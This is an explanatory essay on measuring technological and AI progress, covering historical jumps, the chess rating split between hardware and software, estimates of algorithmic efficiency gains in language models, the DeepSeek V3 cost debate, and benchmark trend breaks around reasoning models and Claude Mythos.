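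Whether progress stays fast after a jump may depend on what caused the jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, but the *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years. In the survey, 15 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. This is weak evidence that a jump usually brings faster progress, because the count came from a quick look at the data and many of the trends have few data points.

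### The choice of measure and curve

The first transatlantic telegraph shows how much the choice of measure matters. It took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, and AI Impacts estimated the jump as equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. On a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information sent per second multiplied by the distance, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

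Nuclear weapons were an enormous advance in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar, for which the data are poor. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, and 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure still standing.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead. But the researchers had no long record for ships in general, so they used British warships, which had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The curve fits the earlier data better than an exponential does, but it can't have been a sound guide for much longer because it predicts ships of unlimited size.

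### The chess jump of 2008

Computer chess offers a rare chance to separate progress in hardware from progress in software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association used thousands of games on standard machines to rate programs. At the end of 2007 its top program, Rybka 2.3.1, had an Elo rating of 2,935. A year later the leader was Deep Rybka 3, with 3,238. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point gain put it a little over four years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* lists this as a four-year jump in an otherwise very regular record.

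The association had also changed its hardware. It had tested the earlier leaders on a 1.2 GHz computer with one processor core, and in 2008 it introduced a 2.4 GHz computer with four. Later it ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old machine as well, and ChessBase, which sold the program, published the results in *Rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*. By then the ratings had shifted slightly. Deep Rybka 3 had 3,227 points on the new machine and 3,066 on the old one, where Rybka 2.3.1 had 2,925. The better program therefore accounts for 141 points of the gain and the better hardware for 161.

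The split is approximate, because Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the old machine and its rating there could be off by about 50 points either way. But there is other evidence that the software improved. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found large jumps at about the same time on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware. She also reported that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the change of machine, somewhat less than Deep Rybka 3 did.

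From 2001 to 2007 every leader on the Swedish list used the same type of machine, so the rise in the top rating from 2,709 to 2,935, or about 38 points a year, gives a trend for software alone. At that pace, a gain of 141 points in one year is 3.7 years of progress, which puts the new program 2.7 years ahead of the trend. Excluding the gain from new hardware removes more than half of the points but only about a third of the jump in years, because progress without new hardware had also been slower.

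The top rating then hardly moved for five years, and by the end of 2013 its lead over the earlier trend was almost gone. It stood at 3,241, while the pace before the jump, which Grace put at about 50 points a year, would have taken the 2007 rating to 3,235 by then. The plateau may be partly an artefact, since the list's top rating sometimes fell even though the older programs were still available and could not have become worse.

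The chess calculation works because the association tested one program on two machines, and so measured directly how much difference the hardware made. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the ships, bridges and weapons in the survey.

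## Separating better algorithms from more compute and data

Researchers can repeat the chess comparison in any field where old programs still run. Language models are harder to compare this way, because training a 2012 design with today's compute would cost too much. Researchers therefore either test old and new designs at small scale, or use results from hundreds of published models to estimate statistically how much compute, data and better methods each contributed.

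### Tests on fixed hardware

Katja Grace's 2013 study, the source of some of the chess evidence, covered six fields, including factoring large numbers and simulating physics. Over the periods she examined, the gains from better algorithms were typically about 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

A later experiment compared software and hardware progress using SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. As Ho and colleagues recount, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so about twenty years of better software helped roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware.

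The relative contributions of algorithms and hardware can differ even between closely related problems. Koch and colleagues compared optimisation software from about 2001 and 2020, a period in which hardware became about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made linear programs 9 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 50 times faster.

For neural networks, researchers usually fix a level of performance and measure how much compute is needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown retrained published image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

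### Ablations, and methods that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. They ran ablations on a small language model, removing individual components to measure how much each contributed.

Their model was a transformer, the design that has dominated language modelling since soon after its invention in 2017. They undid later refinements one at a time, such as newer ways of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying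 the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped.

The team took figures for some other improvements from earlier studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. These brought the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

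Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some methods help more in larger training runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared how quickly their errors fell as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

A gap like this keeps widening if the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose an LSTM's avoidable error is proportional to C^(−a) and a transformer's to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a and b were equal, this ratio would be the same at every scale, which is almost exactly what happened with the refinements made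 after 2017.

The team extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. A DeepMind team found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a finding now called the Chinchilla rule. The remaining refinements contributed a factor of 2.6.

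The total is about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate the team set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

These totals rest on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the saving is supposed to reach 352-fold. An earlier version of the work put the total at 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes, but the revision halved it. LSTMs might also scale better than the curve implies, because few people have tried to tune them for large runs. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 6.6-fold for 10^22 operations, though their formula allowed the gain to grow little with scale.

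If the finding holds even roughly, any rate of algorithmic progress has to be stated relative to a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

A public competition gives a cleaner measurement at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible, using the same data and the same eight GPUs. The starting point resembles GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the winning entries to estimate a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Almost all of it came from using fewer operations rather than running the same operations faster.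 Some of the winning tricks probably work only at this size, so even 1.6 may be too high for larger models.

### Accounting with a scaling law

The statistical approach starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A and B set the size of the errors from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is about 6ND operations.

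In 2024, Ho and colleagues modeled algorithmic progress by letting each parameter and each token become more useful over time. They replaced the number of parameters, N, with N·e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and the number of tokens, D, with D·e^(β′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year a model appeared and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. If β′ is 0.35, for example, a given amount of data has the effect of about twice as much after two years. Compute depends on N times D, so its efficiency grows at a rate of α′ + β′.

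They fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and chose it from around 90 variants by testing how well each predicted models left out of the fit. This fit produced their eight-month halving time for compute (more precisely 8.4 months, or a factor of about 2.7 a year). The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, but the published version by Ho and colleagues has a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

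Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. The total is very sensitive to the rate assumed, since a halving every 8.4 months compounds to only about 7,400-fold over nine years. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold gain between two models in their data, and they warned that some newer methods might do little for small models.

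The fit also has to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, even though later models usually had both. It can do so only because models from the same year differed in size and data. Those differences were not random, because companies choose how much to train after seeing how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

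Suppose companies with better algorithms need less data to lead, and so collect less. Larger datasets will tend to go with worse algorithms, which will make extra data look less useful than it is. The analyst will attribute too much of the improvement to time, which the formula treats as algorithmic progress. If companies with better algorithms collect more data instead, the analyst will underestimate algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

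Some evidence suggests that the bias is large. Experiments with fixed algorithms gave a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The ratio suggests that the estimated growth rate of efficiency could be nine times too high, in which case the true gain would be about 12% a year rather than 2.7-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

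Anson Ho accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the objection might be "quite a devastating rebuttal". Yet in the same article he raised his own estimate to about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, partly because the earlier figure had left out gains from post-training. Post-training takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further into something like a reasoning model.

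### The dispute over catching up

Some of the fastest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, took models released between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he listed every model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold by his preferred weighted average.

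One commenter objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter agreed that the objection was wrong.

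The method is still very sensitive to single models. The compute needed to reach one score level fell 30,000-fold a year, while for another it fell only about 2-fold. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in their 2025 work on the Epoch Capabilities Index and considered it "quite unreliable". Their results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

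Catching up is also easier than leading. Followers know that the result is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can often train on text generated by the leader's model. The commenter added that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. But the two forecasts for the next year were similar. At one high score level, Scher's implied a 20-fold drop and the commenter's implied about 13-fold.

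### Data as a purchase and as a method

Scaling-law analyses measure data by the number of tokens and ignore quality. If a company pays experts to write worked solutions, has researchers build a better filter for web pages, or uses a large model to write practice problems for a small one, its next model may do better with the same number of tokens. The first takes money, the second effort and the third compute, but an analyst sees the same unexplained improvement each time and calls it algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the name is misleading for this reason.

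According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can look like an even larger algorithmic advance. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT and used 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

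Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and methods by experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the usual measure, loss, can't be meaningfully compared across different datasets. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

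These experiments used at most 10^19 operations, and the result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection helps them more. Patel and Han also think that newer recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which small runs would not show.

Gundlach doubts the conclusion for another reason. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with at most a tenth of the original training tokens. However, OpenAI had probably trained on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text and an amount better suited to the model's size. Gundlach guesses that better text alone gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain over that period.

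| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes together, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Methods only, GPT-2 scale, from 2019 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly methods, at the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Everything except model size and token count, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's guess for all training, including post-training | 10× |
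| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The estimates in the table can't simply be averaged, because those at the top come from small models and exclude post-training, while those at the bottom include the benefit of learning from stronger models.

### Why the shares are not unique

Even perfect data would not settle how much of a gain belongs to each cause. In an invented example, a laboratory triples its compute and adopts a method that is twice as efficient. Its effective compute would be:

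| | Old compute | Triple compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 300 |
| New method | 200 | 600 |

The total rise is 500. If an analyst changes compute first, compute adds 200 and the method adds 300. If the analyst changes the method first, the method adds 100 and compute adds 400. Compute therefore accounts for either 40% or 80% of the gain, depending on the order.

Calculating what the laboratory would have lost without each change doesn't help separate their effects. Without the extra compute it would have reached 200, a loss of 400. Without the new method it would have reached 300, a loss of 300. The losses add up to 700, which is more than the whole gain, because 200 of the gain required both changes and is included in both losses.

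One remedy is to average over every possible order, which gives what economists call Shapley values. Here compute would get 300 and the method 200. Ho and colleagues used this approach to attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and data, depending on which models they compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* used its own accounting and found that the share due to scaling in the best models rose from 77% to 88% over the period it covered.

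Another remedy is to use logarithms. Tripling and doubling make a sixfold gain in either order, so compute's share is always log 3 / log 6, or 61%. But this works only if the method doubles efficiency at every scale. If the method had no effect at the old level of compute, the bottom-left figure would be 100 instead of 200. Compute's share would then be 100% if the method changed first, but still 61% if compute changed first.

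In Patel and Han's results, the separate gains of 12 from data and 3.7 from recipes multiply to 44, but their estimate for the newest data and recipe together, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. If we credit data with its full factor of 12, just 1.25 is left for the recipes, and data's share is 92% on a logarithmic scale. If we credit the recipes with their full 3.7, only about 4 is left for data, and its share falls to 52%. Noise in the benchmarks may explain part of the mismatch between 44 and 15.

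Better algorithms are also hard to separate from more compute because companies spend more on methods that look promising. According to Ho and colleagues, compute for language models rose sharply around 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared. They attribute most later progress to compute. But companies might never have bought that compute if the transformer had not scaled so well, and in that sense the transformer caused part of the gain attributed to compute.

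Compute also influences which algorithms researchers keep. A method that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory without much compute might discard it. The shares only divide up the progress that occurred, so working out what would have happened without the transformer, or without the money, requires a separate argument about how people would have behaved.

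### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Both were free to download. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in value, a record one-day loss at the time. Investors had assumed that leading models required enormous spending on chips, and DeepSeek appeared to have built one without it.

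The $5.6 million covered much less than many people thought. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours of V3's final training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Comparing the $5.6 million with the whole budget of an American company was therefore a mistake. The figure had been public for a month before the market fell.

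That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was in line with an existing trend. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets beside a similar estimate by Ho and colleagues. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei allowed for almost a year of falling costs, nearly a factor of four, and for another factor of two because he considered V3 the weaker model. By that reckoning, it would have been normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

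V3 was therefore on trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million. If Sonnet had cost $30 million, V3 should have cost less than $4 million, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend. Amodei was judging a competitor and arguing in the same essay for limits on chip sales to China, and he gave no exact cost for Sonnet. His argument still holds up fairly well, because it depends only on a rate of decline that others had estimated before DeepSeek became famous.

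V3 looks exceptional when compared instead with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama, yet V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute in five months. At 3-fold a year, the expected reduction would have been 1.6-fold, and even at Scher's 60-fold a year it would have been only 5.5-fold.

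But Llama 3.1-405B is one of the models the commenter had called inefficient. It used its entire network for every token, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that avoiding this usually gives a gain of about twofold. The comparison with Sonnet is more informative about the frontier, though it relies on a cost that Anthropic has not published in detail. V3 was clearly much more efficient than Meta's model, and probably an ordinary advance on the best American ones.

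R1 is harder to classify because so much depends on what came before it. Epoch AI notes that if training efficiency improves severalfold each year, it is not very mysterious that DeepSeek approached o1 within months, especially if it relied heavily on distillation. If it did, another company would have paid for part of the compute behind R1.

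## What trend lines fitted to benchmark scores can show

R1 belonged to the first generation of reasoning models, which OpenAI started in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. If these models changed the pace of progress, benchmark scores should have followed a different trend line afterwards. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this by fitting curves to four sets of scores. Such curves describe the raw trend, so they can show that the pace changed and roughly when, but other evidence is needed to explain why.

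### Four measures and eight curves

The first two measures were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. The third measure combined several mathematics tests of very different difficulty. The fourth came from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. For the mathematics and WeirdML results, Epoch AI calculated ability scores much as it does for the ECI.

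It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the fitting procedure adjusts.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | a + bt, with b changing at one date | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
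| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady speed-up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speed-up that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at the date t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable constants usually fits past scores better, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on models they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve to them, and measured the error in its predictions of later scores. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The main result was the typical error over the following six months, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance. A longer period would have been a harder test of forecasting, but there was too little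 data to use one.

Frequent releases can also distort a trend, because a company that puts out many small updates adds more points to the graph without necessarily improving any faster. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, one with a smooth rise between records and one without.

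Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics tests had sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures. But on any one of them, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters little for a forecast six months ahead, but over several years two straight lines and a hyperbola give very different forecasts.

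Testing on later data also doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection that somebody can always find a suitable trend in hindsight. It penalises curves that fit noise, but Epoch AI still had to decide which curves to test, and by 2026 it knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for them. The line with an optional bend is less open to this objection because the date of the bend came from the fitting procedure.

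The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of a speed-up. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained their models much for such conditions. However, the WeirdML data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

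### How large the break was

Epoch AI later published separate ECI trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using scores from 1 September 2026. The line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release rises by 14 points a year. The line fitted to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

The reasoning line also starts higher. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, it stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. This level shift of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope for the rest.

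The size of the speed-up depends on where the older trend line begins. Going from 6 points a year to 14 is a speed-up of well over 100%, but Epoch AI estimated 90% in a previous analysis of about four years of ECI data, which included models older than GPT-4. In that data, a straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 rises by about 6 points a year, while one that starts three months earlier with DeepMind's Gopher rises by about 10. Epoch AI's estimate of Gopher's score is very rough, with a 90% interval from 82 to 110, so the steeper line isn't necessarily more accurate. But if the old pace was really 10 points a year, reasoning models sped up progress by less than 50%.

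The same analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Estimated break dates can easily be off by several months. Non-reasoning models may also have already been improving faster. The ECI record rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best non-reasoning score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5. This comparison uses only three models, and GPT-4's score could be several points too high or too low, so it only weakly suggests that reasoning may not fully explain the faster progress.

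### Why the date does not identify the cause

A break shows that something important changed at about that time, but several things changed then. According to Epoch AI, developers were using reinforcement learning much more, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models began to produce reasoning tokens, the text in which they work through a problem. Developers also increased inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to respond.

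Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through a problem for longer, and longer reasoning requires more inference compute. Because all three grew over the same few months, each would fit the graph about equally well, so no choice of curve can separate their effects.

The two explanations have different consequences for future progress, however. If the speed-up came from a better training method, it might continue for as long as researchers kept improving the method. If it came mostly from using more compute per answer, the pace would depend on how long customers were willing to pay for it. A developer that spends very little at first can increase its spending a hundredfold quite quickly, but the next hundredfold increase is much harder.

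Comparing two closely related models can rule out some causes. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress on the non-reasoning line. A larger initial training run can't explain the gain, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and both models had the same initial training on text. By DeepSeek's own figures, the extra training for R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as V3's final training run. But R1 differs from V3 in its reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and inference compute, so the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

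How R1 compares with the input-adjusted trend depends on which inputs an analyst counts, as with AlphaGo Zero. R1 was far above trend if only training compute is counted, but some of its gain came from using more compute on each answer.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, and the companies targeted them. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, as it probably would have if reasoning tokens alone had been enough. This is weak evidence that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, because there is little early WeirdML data. Progress may therefore have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

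### A sudden jump at Anthropic

The 2024 break is now visible in more than a dozen record-setting models. Claude Mythos Preview was harder to judge because it was a single data point. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and did not release it to the public. Anthropic reported that Mythos was well above the trend of its earlier models.

That trend came from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI includes hundreds of benchmarks, most private. Few results connect these with the public benchmarks, so an AECI score can't be read directly as an ECI score.

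Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores, allowed the slope to change at one chosen model, and divided the new slope by the old one. With the change placed at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the change placed at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

The slopes before the break are almost identical, so nearly all the difference comes from the period after it. Opus 4.5 came out more than four months before Mythos, and the models in between improved at the normal rate, so starting the new slope at Opus 4.5 averages the jump with ordinary progress. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends almost entirely on how much better Mythos was and on the 61 days between the two models.

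Because the period is so short, each extra point in Mythos's score adds about 6 points a year to the slope and almost 0.4 to the ratio. On the public ECI, the 90% interval for a leading model usually extends about three points either way. An error of that size in Mythos's score would change the ratio by more than 1. The AECI may be more precise because it uses more tests, but the ratio would still be very sensitive to small errors.

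The announcement date matters just as much. At 67.4 points a year, the line rises by about 11 points in 61 days. The writer Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the gap could reasonably be counted as three months, because Anthropic would have needed more time to release Mythos fully. The same 11-point rise over three months would give a ratio of just under 3.

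Both ratios are also based on the assumption that the jump was a change of pace, but a single result would fit a one-time rise of about 9 points, with no change of pace, equally well. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

### Possible explanations

Mythos may have been an outlier, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the reasoning trend when it came out, and Opus 4.6 about 2 points below. Todd cites an outside estimate that converts Mythos's AECI score to about 161 on the public scale, though he had heard this was slightly too high. The trend at the time was 159.5. By this estimate, Mythos was at most about six weeks ahead of the trend for the best models from all companies, though far ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

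Todd presented the two indexes as conflicting, and guessed that Anthropic's contained more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long series of actions by itself. A reader pointed out that the conversion had used Anthropic's own data. The conversion is therefore not an independent check on Mythos's score, but it changes the comparison by setting Mythos beside models from OpenAI and Google. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if Anthropic had been behind and then caught up quickly.

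Anthropic may also have used an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the Opus models, from which Todd inferred that it was about five times larger. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of compute implies a gain of roughly 9 ECI points for a tenfold increase, or 6 points for a fivefold one. Mythos's gain exceeded two months of ordinary progress by about 5 points using Todd's reading of Anthropic's graph, or about 9 points using the steeper fitted line. Five times the training compute could therefore account for most or perhaps all of the excess.

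The calculation is approximate, partly because it applies an estimate from the public index to an internal one. Price is also an indirect guide to training compute, since Anthropic may have charged a higher margin for a scarce product. But if Anthropic made the model five times larger and increased the data in proportion, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the training run would have needed 25 times as much compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that the run used about 10^27 operations. That is close to the industry's long-run trend for the largest models, so Mythos could have been a sudden increase in compute for Anthropic without being unusual for the industry.

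Agentic skills may also build on one another. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to complete a task lasting several weeks may need few new skills to complete one lasting several months. Time horizons would then grow faster and faster. One of Todd's readers objected that people do not learn this way, because a junior programmer who can handle a project of a few weeks is still a long way from directing a large one for years.

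Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and that it had interviewed the people responsible. It gave outside reviewers further details but did not publish them, calling them "research-sensitive". Anthropic's account is direct evidence from people who know how the model was made, but it doesn't show how much the new methods added compared with extra compute. Both could easily have contributed, and the interviews could cover only the gains Anthropic had identified.

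Of the possible explanations, AI assistance would matter most for the future, because each improved model could help produce the next. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Mythos could not have done much of the research that led to its own creation. Opus 4.6 is more relevant, and Anthropic's researchers thought it had roughly doubled their productivity. Todd considered such estimates much too high, because METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt estimated the true productivity gain from Mythos at about 1.6-fold.

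A large gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in progress, because new ideas still have to be tested on scarce chips. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress about 1.2-fold. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain would speed it up less than twofold. Both are well below the threefold speedup needed to make six months of progress in two months. Todd thought chance, catching up or a larger training run were more likely explanations, though he did not rule out the others.

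### What followed Mythos

Todd used the past relationship between the AECI and METR's results to predict that Mythos would have a time horizon of about 40 hours. Another outside estimate, 87 hours, came from multiplying two months by Anthropic's ratio of 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress. Assuming that the time horizon doubles every three months, that is enough to double Opus 4.6's 12 hours almost three times. Six months of progress would have given two doublings, or 48 hours, so most of the difference between the predictions came from uncertainty about the size of the jump.

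METR could establish only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to measure it more precisely. The longest task would have taken a person about 30 hours. Two months of ordinary progress from Opus 4.6, with a doubling every three months, would have given 19 hours. METR's result was therefore compatible with both predictions and with no jump at all. Even before Mythos, the comparison with the trend depended on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend on the 50% time horizon, but on trend or slightly below it at 80%.

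Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on Anthropic's old AECI line. If the company had found a method that improved all its models, Opus 4.7 might have been expected to jump too. Its ordinary score fits better with the explanation that Mythos jumped because of its size. But Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 before any such method was ready, and nine days is far too short for researchers using Mythos to have improved it.

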